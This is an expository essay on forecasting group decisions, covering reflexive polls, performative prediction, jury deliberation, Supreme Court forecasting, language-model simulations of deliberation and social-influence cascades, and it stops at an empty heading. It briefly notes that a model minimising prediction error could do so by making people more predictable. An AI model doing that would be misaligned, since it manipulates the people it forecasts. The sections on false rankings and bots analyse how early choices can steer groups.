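Forecasts about groups can come true even when everyone hears them. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did the social scientist Herbert Simon the same year in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Both papers deal with reflexive predictions, which change the behaviour they are about. Their solution is to forecast what people will do after hearing the forecast.

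Suppose that a pollster publishes a forecast that a share *p* of voters will vote yes in a referendum, and that some voters respond by supporting whichever side seems weaker. The share who then vote yes is 0.8 − 0.4*p*. If the pollster publishes 65%, only 54% will vote yes. To find a forecast that comes true, the pollster sets the forecast equal to the result:

*p* = 0.8 − 0.4*p*, so *p* = 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.571.

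Publishing 57.1% leads 57.1% of people to vote yes. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because the reaction to the forecast leaves it unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to any continuous reaction, meaning one in which a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the gap between the result and the forecast therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If it changes without jumps, it must be exactly zero somewhere. (With real voters, the result changes in steps of one vote, so the forecast may be off by a tiny amount.)

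A contrarian making a single yes-or-no choice has no fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays correct once they know it, because the only possible forecasts are 0, which leads to 1, and 1, which leads to 0. Scriven argues that contrarians can also defy forecasts of how often they will do something. If the predictor says that they will choose from one half of the options *r*% of the time, they can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. But this rule fails when *r* is 50, because the contrarian then does exactly what the predictor said. To avoid a fixed point, the contrarian needs a rule with a jump, such as always choosing from that half if the forecast is 50% or lower and never doing so if it is higher.

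A crowd can smooth out these jumps. Suppose 1,000 people like to vote against the expected winner. Each votes yes only if the published forecast of the yes vote is below a personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because about 70% would then vote yes, but a forecast of 50% would be about right. The pollster can therefore publish a correct forecast of the total even though each voter would switch sides if the forecast crossed their limit.

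Scriven objected that many voters in a real electorate may switch at the same point. Suppose that 55% of voters support a candidate, but 10% of the electorate will abandon the candidate if a forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% leads to a result of 45%, and any other forecast leads to 55%, so no published forecast can be right. If only 3% of the electorate would switch, a forecast of 52% would come true. A sudden reaction at 50% is plausible, because that is where the expected winner changes. But voters differ in how much they trust polls and how closely they follow them, which would tend to make the reaction more gradual.

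Even when a correct forecast exists, the pollster has to find it. Scriven notes that this requires knowing two things that the voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast, and how they will react to each possible forecast. A private poll can provide the first, but the second seems harder to learn because it includes reactions to forecasts that nobody has published.

### Models that change their own data

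A pollster who doesn't know how voters will react to a forecast could try correcting it after each vote. Suppose the same electorate votes repeatedly and the pollster always publishes the previous result as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 65%, the results are 54%, 58.4%, 56.6% and 57.3%, gradually approaching 57.1%. Each error is 40% as large as the one before and in the opposite direction.

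This doesn't always work. If voters react more strongly, so that a forecast *p* between 40% and 60% leads to a yes vote of 1.1 − 1.2*p*, the fixed point is 50%. But a pollster who starts at 52% and uses each result as the next forecast gets results of 47.6%, 52.9% and 46.5%. Each error is 20% larger than the last, so the corrections lead away from the correct forecast.

Companies face the same problem when they retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt analysed this problem mathematically. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. A model is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would leave it unchanged.

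Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The error that training tries to reduce has to curve upwards by at least *γ* as the model moves away from the best one, and *β* limits how quickly the slope of that error can change when the model or the data change. The data must respond weakly enough to the model that *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*. With squared error, as in the Brier score, *γ*/*β* is 1 for the pollster. The first electorate has an *ε* of 0.4, which meets the condition, but the second has an *ε* of 1.2, which does not. When the condition fails, retraining might still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

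A stable forecast can still predict individual votes poorly. At the first electorate's fixed point, the forecast of the total is exactly right, but using 57.1% as each person's probability of voting yes gives a Brier score of 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

The most accurate model may even be one that misleads people. Now suppose that voters like to join the winning side, so the share voting yes is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. The stable forecast is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25 for individual votes. If the pollster publishes 100% instead, 80% of people vote yes, and the Brier score improves to 0.20. The forecast of the total is wrong by 20 percentage points, but individual votes are easier to predict because more people vote the same way. A forecast of 0% would score equally well, because it would lower the yes vote to 20%.

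Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error after people have reacted to it. *Outside the Echo Chamber*, by John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), studies how to find the optimal model. But "optimal" refers only to the chosen measure of error. As the pollster's example shows, a system that learns to minimise its prediction error could do so partly by making people more predictable.

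A model can also be stable and accurate while harming the people it is about. Suppose a group of borrowers has a 10% risk of default at the ordinary interest rate and a 15% risk at a higher one, because the larger payments are harder to afford. A bank charges the higher rate whenever its model forecasts a risk above 12%. If the model starts with a forecast of 15%, the bank charges the higher rate, 15% default, and retraining confirms the forecast. If it starts with 10%, the bank charges the ordinary rate, 10% default, and retraining confirms that forecast too. Both forecasts are accurate, but because of the first, 5% of the group default who would otherwise have repaid. The bank can't discover this from its own records unless it sometimes charges a different rate.

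### What disclosure changes

The borrowers in this example react to an interest rate but may not know the forecast behind it. If the bank disclosed the forecast, the borrowers could correct a mistake in their records or point out that they could afford the ordinary rate. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a system expects them to approve a payment could respond by checking the payment again.

But the reviewer might treat the forecast as a recommendation, and a forecaster who knows how people react can take advantage of this. Anyone who wants Ismael's box to flash red only has to tell it "green". Accurate forecasts can influence people too. If a bank's survival depends on whether its depositors expect it to survive, a trusted forecaster can make a prediction of survival or failure come true by publishing it. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner propose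 measuring this influence as how much a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

If a system has to record its forecast in a sealed file and reveal it only after the reviewer has decided, the forecast can't influence that decision. The reviewer still finds out how predictable they were and can take the forecast into account when the next request arrives.

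## How discussion turns members' views into a group decision

A group's decision can be much easier to forecast than its members' individual choices. Discussion tends to make the outcome easier to forecast when most members agree at the start, because the initial majority usually wins. It makes the outcome harder to forecast when the group is evenly split, when someone raises an argument the others hadn't considered, or when members haven't revealed what they think.

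### Voting without discussion

Suppose nine reviewers vote on a request without discussing it, and each independently has a 70% chance of voting yes. A forecast that a particular reviewer will vote yes is right 70% of the time. There are 126 ways to pick five yes voters out of nine, so the probability of exactly five yes votes is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or 17%. Adding the probabilities of six through nine yes votes gives a 90% chance that the majority votes yes. With 25 reviewers, the chance would be 98%.

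If each reviewer is equally likely to vote yes or no, the decision is a coin toss, however many reviewers there are. It can also be a coin toss when most votes are certain. If four reviewers always vote yes, four always vote no and the ninth flips a coin, a forecaster can predict 94% of the votes correctly but only 50% of the decisions.

Like the forecast of the office workers' teas, the 90% figure depends on independence. Suppose that all nine reviewers rely on the same summary of the request, which is favourable 70% of the time. Each still votes yes 70% of the time, but they always vote together, so the panel says yes only 70% of the time too. If they rely on the summary for half of the requests and judge the rest independently, the figure is 80%. Correlated votes therefore make the decision harder to forecast for someone who can't see what the members have in common. But a forecaster who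 has read the summary can predict all nine votes. (Votes also become correlated when members copy choices they can see.)

### From first views to a decision

Discussion can change members' votes before anyone counts them. In 1973, the psychologist James Davis proposed describing this with a social decision scheme, a table with a row for each possible initial split of views and a column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability that a group starting with that split will reach that outcome. For the panel of nine, the probability of a yes is

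*P*(yes) = *p*₀*d*₀ + *p*₁*d*₁ + … + *p*₉*d*₉,

where *p*ₖ is the probability that *k* members favour yes at the start, and *d*ₖ is the probability that a panel with *k* such members ends up saying yes.

The same initial views can lead to very different decisions under different schemes. In each row below, every member independently has a 70% chance of favouring yes at the start.

| What happens in the discussion | Chance that the panel says yes | Accuracy of the best forecast |
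|---|---|---|
| The initial majority always wins | 90% | 90% |
| Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the members | 70% | 70% |
| A single objector can block a yes | 4% | 96% |

If a single objector can block a yes, the decision is easier to predict than under the other schemes, but a forecaster who knew only that members usually favour yes would be wrong 96% of the time. To forecast a group's decision, a forecaster needs to know both what the members think and how the group settles disagreements. Researchers have studied how groups settle disagreements most closely in juries.

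### What juries do after the first ballot

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from two city courts and reconstructed how each jury had voted on its first ballot. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) reports that the minority eventually won in roughly one case in ten, and concludes that deliberation rarely changes the outcome. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues point out in *The Hung Jury* that this conclusion rests on very small numbers. But a later review, mostly of mock juries (volunteers who decide a staged case), also found that the verdict favoured by the majority wins about 90% of the time.

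Hans and colleagues also had questionnaires from jurors in real felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. In 89 trials, a strong majority favoured conviction on the first ballot, but 11 of these juries acquitted. In 71 trials, a strong majority favoured acquittal, but three of these juries convicted. Another two of the 160 juries failed to reach a verdict. Predicting the verdict from the first-ballot majority would therefore have been right in 144 trials, or 90%, while guessing "guilty" every time would have been right in only about half.

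In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analyse the same project and count a majority as strong if it has, for example, at least eight of the 12 jurors. They report that 89% of strong majorities for conviction and 87% of those for acquittal won. The first figure is slightly higher than the earlier count allows, since 11 acquittals in 89 trials leave at most 88% for convictions, but both articles put the overall rate close to nine in ten.

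A predictor would probably do worse if it knew only what jurors thought when they entered the jury room. About two in ten jurors said their jury held its first ballot at the beginning of deliberations, another four in ten said early on, and the remaining four in ten said in the middle or later, when members had had time to influence one another. Waters and Hans also found that 24% of jurors reported changing their minds during deliberations.

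Jurors sometimes join a unanimous verdict they disagree with. In 38% of the trials, at least one juror would have reached a different verdict if deciding alone. Some of these jurors prevented a verdict, but others went along with the majority. A forecaster can therefore predict a jury's verdict correctly and still be wrong about what some of its members believe.

### When a jury starts evenly split

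The first ballot is much less useful for predicting the verdict when it is close. Waters and Hans found that 80% of closely split juries had moved towards conviction or acquittal by the final vote, but a 6–6 vote doesn't indicate which way a jury will move. Closely split juries were also more likely to end without a verdict.

Experiments with mock juries suggested that evenly split juries might be predictable, because they tend to become more lenient. In *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* (1988), Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr formed groups of four in which two people favoured conviction and two favoured acquittal. Some groups could convict only if they were sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, while others could convict if guilt was more likely than not. The side favouring acquittal had an advantage only under the reasonable-doubt rule, probably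 because it needed only to raise a reasonable doubt, while the other side had to remove every such doubt.

Discussion itself seems to have made participants more lenient, since those who privately wrote arguments for both verdicts instead of discussing the case did not become more lenient. In the mock-jury studies that MacCoun and Kerr reviewed, two-thirds majorities won 94% of the time when they favoured acquittal, but only 67% when they favoured conviction.

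Evidence from real trials is less clear. According to Hans and colleagues, Kalven and Zeisel found that five of ten evenly split juries convicted, and a later study found that 71% of 24 such juries did. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) covered 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Among juries without a two-thirds majority on the first ballot, 75% convicted, the opposite of what the experiments would predict.

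Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that the way researchers had coded real-jury data could hide leniency. When they corrected for this in three studies, the side favouring acquittal again had an advantage, although a smaller one than in mock juries. They suggest that the evidence is usually more one-sided in real trials than in experiments. If the case against a defendant is strong, a jury that starts at 6–6 may convict after going through the evidence, even if the reasonable-doubt rule gives the side favouring acquittal some advantage.

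The four-city data also suggest a leniency effect, since 12% of juries with a strong majority for conviction ended up acquitting, while 4% of those with a strong majority for acquittal ended up convicting. But there were only 14 such reversals, so the difference could be due to chance. Forecasting an evenly split jury's verdict from the leniency effect alone would be risky.

Information about the case and the court can help forecast whether a jury will reach a verdict. In the four-city study, every jury whose members rated the evidence as least ambiguous reached one. In a wider survey of large urban areas, an average of 6.2% of state juries ended without a verdict, but the rate ranged from 0.1% in one Washington State county to 14.8% in Los Angeles County.

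### Arguments that strengthen or reverse a majority

Discussion among like-minded people tends to move them further in the direction they already lean, which psychologists call group polarisation. If the members of a panel rate a proposal at 6.5 out of 10 on average, a forecaster should expect their average rating to rise after discussion, but can't predict from this tendency how much it will rise.

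A common explanation is that members of such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, including some that are new to them. Another is that people want to appear at least as committed as the rest of the group. But a group's decisions can be more one-sided than its members' views even if nobody changes their mind. In the panel of nine, each member favours yes 70% of the time, while the majority favours yes 90% of the time. Researchers therefore have to ask members privately before and after a discussion to find out whether it changed their views.

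Sharing arguments can also reverse a majority. Suppose three reviewers are considering a payment. All three know that the supplier is well established and the amount is normal. Each has also noticed a different problem. One saw that the bank account is new, another that a signature is missing, and the third that the invoice number has appeared before. Each reviewer has two reasons to approve and one to reject, so all three would vote to approve. If they share what they noticed, each will have two reasons to approve and three to reject.

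A forecast based only on the reviewers' first views would wrongly predict unanimous approval. A forecast that also used their notes could predict the rejection, provided that the reviewers mention the problems during the discussion.

### How far opinions move in deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey participants about an issue, give them information and a chance to discuss it, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what a representative group of citizens would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it properly.

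*DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polling research by Fishkin and colleagues in which substantial changes in average opinion were "not uncommon". People who disagreed along political lines could also move closer together, at least on complex policy questions that were not mainly symbols of identity. These findings are compatible with group polarisation because the participants come from the whole population and hear arguments from both sides. The polarisation rule is more useful for a committee whose members already agree than for a group chosen to include different views.

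Sometimes discussion leaves the overall split of opinion almost unchanged. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among participants who chose a side, 57.0% at first wanted to resume construction, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026). This share rose to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day discussion session.

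These figures don't show how many participants changed their minds. If 10% of participants had changed from "resume" to "halt" and another 10% had changed the other way, the totals would have stayed the same. Undecided participants could also have joined either side. Still, a forecaster who assumed the totals would not change would have been within about two percentage points in this poll, but much further off in polls where average opinion moved substantially.

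### Guessing the first views

The 90% figure for juries applies to a forecaster who has seen the first ballot. Usually a forecaster has to guess members' views, and mistakes in these guesses can quickly reduce accuracy. Suppose that six of nine reviewers favour yes and that a forecaster identifies each person's view correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. The forecaster will identify the majority side correctly only 67% of the time. If the initial majority wins 90% of the time, the forecaster will predict the decision correctly 64% of the time.

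Lawyers try to guess jurors' first views when they choose a jury. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) gave professional jury consultants and machine-learning models the same pre-trial questionnaires and asked which verdict each juror leaned towards. Two standard kinds of model were significantly more accurate than the consultants' majority vote. The study did not test whether the models could forecast a whole jury's verdict.

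The US Supreme Court is a better test of forecasting the whole decision, because its nine justices decide many cases together and their votes are public. In *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012), Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and from earlier voting records, ignoring what the case was about. The method got 83% of votes right, according to *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using language models to resolve disputes. The justices were much more predictable than they would have been if they voted independently, especially in 5–4 decisions. But forecasters don't know the other eight votes before a decision, so the result shows how strongly the votes are correlated, not how well they can be forecast.

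### Forecasting the Supreme Court

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared advance predictions from legal specialists with those from a statistical model that used only general features of each case. It covered every case argued in the 2002 term. The model did better overall. The specialists were best at predicting the more ideologically extreme justices and had difficulty with those in the centre, whose votes often decide a divided case. They also got the outcome wrong in 34.7% of the unanimous cases.

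That model worked only for one set of justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built one that could still be used when the Court's membership changed. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained it only on earlier terms, using features such as the legal issue, the lower court and how often each justice had voted to reverse earlier decisions. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes. Always predicting that the Court would uphold the lower court's decision would have been right in 60% of cases. Over the past century, the model outperformed a stronger baseline by nearly 5%.

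The model was slightly less accurate on cases than on votes, which suggests that it tended to misjudge several justices in the same case. If its errors were independent, we might expect cases to be easier to predict than votes, as in the panel of nine. An accuracy of 72% on votes would then be enough to identify the winner in 92% of unanimous cases, though in only 57% of 5–4 cases.

More recent models have predicted case outcomes more accurately. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on 15 years of decisions, filings and oral arguments, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024.

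| Forecaster | Period | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 term | 74% | 82% |
| Crowd of human forecasters | 2024 term | 80% | 76% |

The crowd predicted more individual votes correctly than Stiglitz's model but fewer case outcomes. Feldman, who writes a newsletter on court statistics, explains that forecasters can get most of the votes right and still miss the outcome if they are wrong about the members who decide the majority. Feldman also notes that the Court rules for the side that brought the appeal at least 66% of the time, so the model's 82% improves on the baseline of always picking that side by up to 16 percentage points. The model's six-point lead over the crowd is less certain because it amounts to only four or five cases in a term of about 70, and Stiglitz advises caution about the small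 sample.

Controversial decisions were not necessarily hard to forecast. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to decide its most contentious cases. Many of these cases divide the justices along familiar ideological lines, so their past votes are a good predictor of how they will vote.

Including the oral arguments also improved the model's predictions a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A plausible reason is that some justices show more of their views through their questions. Public discussion can therefore make a decision easier to forecast by revealing members' views, even if it changes nobody's mind.

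General-purpose language models may rely too heavily on ideology when they forecast court decisions. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every case argued in the 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. A forecaster who knows where members stand on the main question can still be wrong if the group finds a smaller question on which they agree.

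### Simulating the discussion with language models

A predictor could simulate each member and have the simulated members talk to one another, instead of forecasting the outcome directly. Jang and colleagues tested this on the Shin-Kori poll with six language models, including two versions of GPT-6. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. As a group, the simulated citizens matched the panel in initial opinions, sex and age. They answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

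| Share in favour of resuming construction | At first | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Six simulated panels | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. They missed the final figure by 10 to 29 percentage points, whereas a prediction that the panel would keep its initial opinion would have missed by about two. The models could name the real outcome when asked directly, but this doesn't seem to have caused the errors, since using a fictional name for the plant brought no model more than two points closer to the real panel.

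Part of the problem was that the models had to guess each person's first view. Jang and colleagues gave them only five facts about each person, and demographic facts also helped little in Park and colleagues' simulations of individuals. When the models received each respondent's real first answer, their final results were closer to the panel's, mostly because the simulated citizens kept the side they had been given.

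The simulated discussions also worked differently from human ones. In a control condition, each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements. The final results were within nine percentage points of those from the debates, so much of the change in opinion didn't depend on hearing anyone else. Jang and colleagues also presented the same counter-argument with different labels for its source. Fewer simulated citizens changed sides when it was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label, while 81–93% changed sides when it was labeled as coming from their own previous turn.

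In separate debates about Korean environmental and family policy, simulated groups using one GPT-6 model started with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group reached nearly the same final position. In real juries, by contrast, the initial split is the best predictor of the verdict. The real Shin-Kori session was richer than its simulation because it had expert presentations, questions and moderators, but that can't explain why starting positions mattered so little in the simulated debates.

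Members of simulated groups can also change their views too rarely. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), language models played the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other 11 to acquit. The most common result was no verdict, because the dissenter did not change the other simulated jurors' votes. Only one model, Llama-4-Scout, ever reached a verdict. The film shows an unusual jury, so failing to reproduce its ending is weak evidence about whether a model could forecast a typical jury's decision. But real juries fail to reach a verdict in only about 6% of trials, so a simulation that usually ends without one would forecast them poorly too.

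A better forecast might use language models only to estimate members' first views, then apply a social decision scheme based on the group's past decisions to predict the group's decision. For example, if a review panel had followed its initial majority in 45 of its last 50 decisions, a predictor could use that rate without simulating the conversation. It would still have trouble with even splits and with objections that no member had yet mentioned.

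## Social influence and group outcomes that do not repeat

Seeing what others have chosen can change a person's own choice, even when nobody gives reasons. Researchers call this social influence. It can make a group's decision hard to forecast even for someone who knows every member's tendencies, because a few early choices that happen to go one way can sway the people who choose later. If the same group started again, it might reach the opposite result.

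### How a cascade starts

Suppose 1,001 people vote on a proposal, and each has a 55% chance of privately favouring yes, independently of the others. If they vote in secret, yes has a 99.9% chance of winning.

Now suppose they vote aloud, one at a time. Each person adds their own view to the votes so far and votes for whichever side is then ahead. If the sides are tied, they vote for the one they privately favour.

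The first person votes on their own view alone. If they vote yes and the second person favours no, the second person counts one view for each side and votes no. The votes are then tied, so the third person is in the same position as the first. But if the first two people both vote yes, a third person who favours no counts two against one and votes yes. The lead is now three, so the fourth person and everyone after them also vote yes. This is a cascade, in which people copy earlier choices whatever they privately think.

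The first two people both vote yes with probability 0.55², or 30.25%, and both vote no with probability 0.45², or 20.25%. Otherwise the score is level and the next two people face the same situation. The probability that yes wins is therefore

0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025) ≈ 60%.

The best forecast is now right only 60% of the time, although nobody's private view has changed. The number of yes votes is also harder to forecast. In a secret ballot, yes would get between 520 and 581 votes about 95% of the time. In a cascade, it gets nearly all of the votes or hardly any. To forecast the result, even someone who knew every private view would also need to know who was going to vote first.

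Real people usually give their own views more weight than this, so only experiments can show how much early choices matter in practice.

### The music market

Outside the laboratory, a song becomes a hit or a flop only once, so nobody can check whether it would happen again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a music website with several separate histories for the same songs. In two experiments, a total of 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

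About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each joined one of eight "worlds", with about 700 people per world in each experiment. They also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in a world. They measured a song's unpredictability by the average difference in its share between every pair of worlds, then averaged this over all 48 songs. For example, if a song has 2% of downloads in one world, 3% in another and 5% in a third, the differences are one, two and three percentage points, so its unpredictability is two points.

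Some of this variation is chance, since a song averaged only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the participants who saw no counts into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves in the same way. The shares varied significantly more between the eight worlds than between these halves.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity more noticeable. The results became less predictable, and the most popular songs took an even larger share of downloads. However, the participants also differed, with 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, but it makes the comparison between the experiments less secure than the comparison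 between worlds.

A song's quality still limited how well or badly it could do. Salganik and colleagues defined quality as popularity among participants who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else was possible. Someone who knew the quality of every song could have ruled out some winners but not predicted which song would win. The winner might still have seemed obvious afterwards, because social influence made people within each world appear to agree more about music.

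*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) used the same data and found that the counts influenced which songs people tried. They did not influence whether people downloaded a song after hearing it, so popularity seems to have directed people's attention without changing their taste.

### Parties that swapped sides

Political opinions can depend on early choices too. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, participants could see which party's members had been more likely to agree so far, but not by how much. In two others, participants there saw nothing about earlier answers.

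On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were the more supportive party in some of the eight worlds and Republicans in others. For example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one world while most Republicans opposed it, but the parties took the opposite sides in four other worlds. The more supportive party differed between any two worlds 49% of the time, so knowing which party it was in one world predicted which it would be in another about as well as a coin toss.

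The gap in support between the parties also differed by an average of 28 percentage points between these worlds. Macy and colleagues report a difference of only 0.6 points between random halves of the participants who saw no earlier answers. That seems too small, because each half had only about 115 people from each party, and chance alone should produce a difference of around seven points. The 28-point difference is still about four times what chance should produce.

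The results were much easier to forecast once people had started answering. The gap between the parties among the first ten respondents correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. For the gap in the two worlds without social influence, Macy and colleagues give the correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another (0.18 is roughly the square of 0.43, which may explain the discrepancy). By either figure, a forecaster would have done better to wait for ten answers than to study what the parties thought beforehand. Researchers who watch a post's early shares before forecasting its spread have the same advantage.

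Macy and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 2,310 people, who could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and make their prediction. These steps seem to have weakened social influence. The result's correlation with the first ten responses fell to 0.42, while its correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. Existing views therefore predict the result better when people pay less attention to one another.

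*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) describes a mathematical model with a similar result. If each party is evenly split on an issue, and people like to agree with their own party and disagree with the other, a small change in one party can lead the two to take opposite sides. The model and the experiments are more relevant to new issues than to old ones. Macy and colleagues chose statements on which the parties had few settled views, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on issues such as reproductive rights.

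### When an early lead lasts

An early lead can also fade. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happen to pick it. If the next group gives equal weight to their own preferences and to A's popularity, 55% of them will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If this group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%. Only 45% of the following group will then choose A, and its share keeps falling towards 15%.

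An option keeps its lead only if people who see its popularity choose it at least as often as earlier people did. In an experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, many participants copied earlier mistakes, but too few to keep a wrong majority from shrinking. Each participant saw one coloured ball and everyone's earlier guesses, then guessed which of two urns the ball had come from. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next ones were wrong, and when 64% were wrong, 57% of the next ones were.

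In the music market, the songs' ranking by downloads also seems to have moved closer to their ranking by quality over time. Van de Rijt calculated the correlation between the two rankings in each of the eight worlds, and the table shows the average.

| How the site listed songs | First half of downloads | Second half | Second half, expected without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
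| Most popular first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When songs were listed in random order, the effect of early luck had almost disappeared among later downloads. When the most popular songs were listed first, more of the effect remained, and in one of the eight worlds the correlation between downloads and quality fell. Salganik and colleagues had expected that adding participants would make little difference, because their measure of unpredictability had levelled off. But that measure counts every download since the start, so it responds slowly when later participants behave differently.

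Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven two-option questions, mostly about taste. In one version, the less popular option started with a false lead of about 110 choices to 10, and 3,500 people then answered each question. The option people preferred when choosing on their own still won every time.

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why Macy's worlds diverged while van de Rijt's corrected themselves. People may respond sharply to which option is ahead, even if its lead is tiny. Suppose that when two options are equally popular, 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B. If A is slightly behind, 35% choose it, but if it is slightly ahead, 55% do. This 20-point jump is larger than the 10-point difference in appeal. Once A is ahead, more than half of the next people choose it, so it can stay ahead permanently.

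Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the less appealing option can keep its lead whenever the jump is larger than the difference in appeal. With a jump of 20 points and a difference of 10, the chance that it does is at least 13%. They tested the rule on data from Macy and colleagues, van de Rijt and an experiment with factual questions. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where the jump was larger than the difference in appeal, but for only five of the 26 where it was not.

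This strongly supports the rule as an explanation but gives weaker support for it as a forecasting method, because the main analysis estimated the jumps and checked the results on the same data. Some worlds had only 100 participants, so a lead that lasted to the end might have disappeared later.

The jump tended to be larger for geometry questions, which require expertise, than for questions of taste. Reviewers who are unsure about a technical request may therefore be especially likely to follow a narrow majority. Telling them only which side is ahead could make this worse, because they could not tell a one-vote lead from a 50-vote lead.

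### False rankings

An outcome that is hard to predict can still be easy to steer. In the example with 1,001 voters, anyone who controls the first two votes can decide the result without knowing any voter's opinion.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested this kind of steering in another music market, with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, downloads built up normally before the researchers reversed the rankings. The most popular song swapped its position and download count with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the false order.

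Van de Rijt found that the swap had promoted the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and that the worse song's advantage then shrank in all 20. The best songs recovered particularly strongly. Among the later participants, the song that had originally been first was already getting more downloads than the song that had replaced it, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

False popularity is therefore most useful to someone who needs only a temporary effect or wants to tip a choice between similar options. In van de Rijt's work, false popularity took hundreds of choices to correct. A panel of nine reviewers finishes after nine votes, so a false lead that would eventually disappear in a large market could still decide the panel's vote.

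### Bots in the group

Software can easily supply false early choices. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) defines herding as choosing mainly by popularity instead of expected benefit, and finds that people still herd irrationally when they interact with bots. People exploited herding before there were bots, for example by paying others to applaud at a theatre or placing fake bids at an auction.

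The timing of a bot's choice may matter more than the number of bots. In the 1,001-person example, two bots that vote yes at the start decide the outcome, but 100 bots that join after a cascade for no has begun can't reverse it if they follow the same rule as everyone else.

AI agents could also cause a cascade without intending to deceive. If the first two members of a panel are copies of the same model, they will probably agree, and the people who vote next may treat their votes as two independent opinions. In the example, the first two people agree only about half the time. Two identical agents that always agree would start a cascade every time, and the group would adopt the model's answer.

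### Private first judgments

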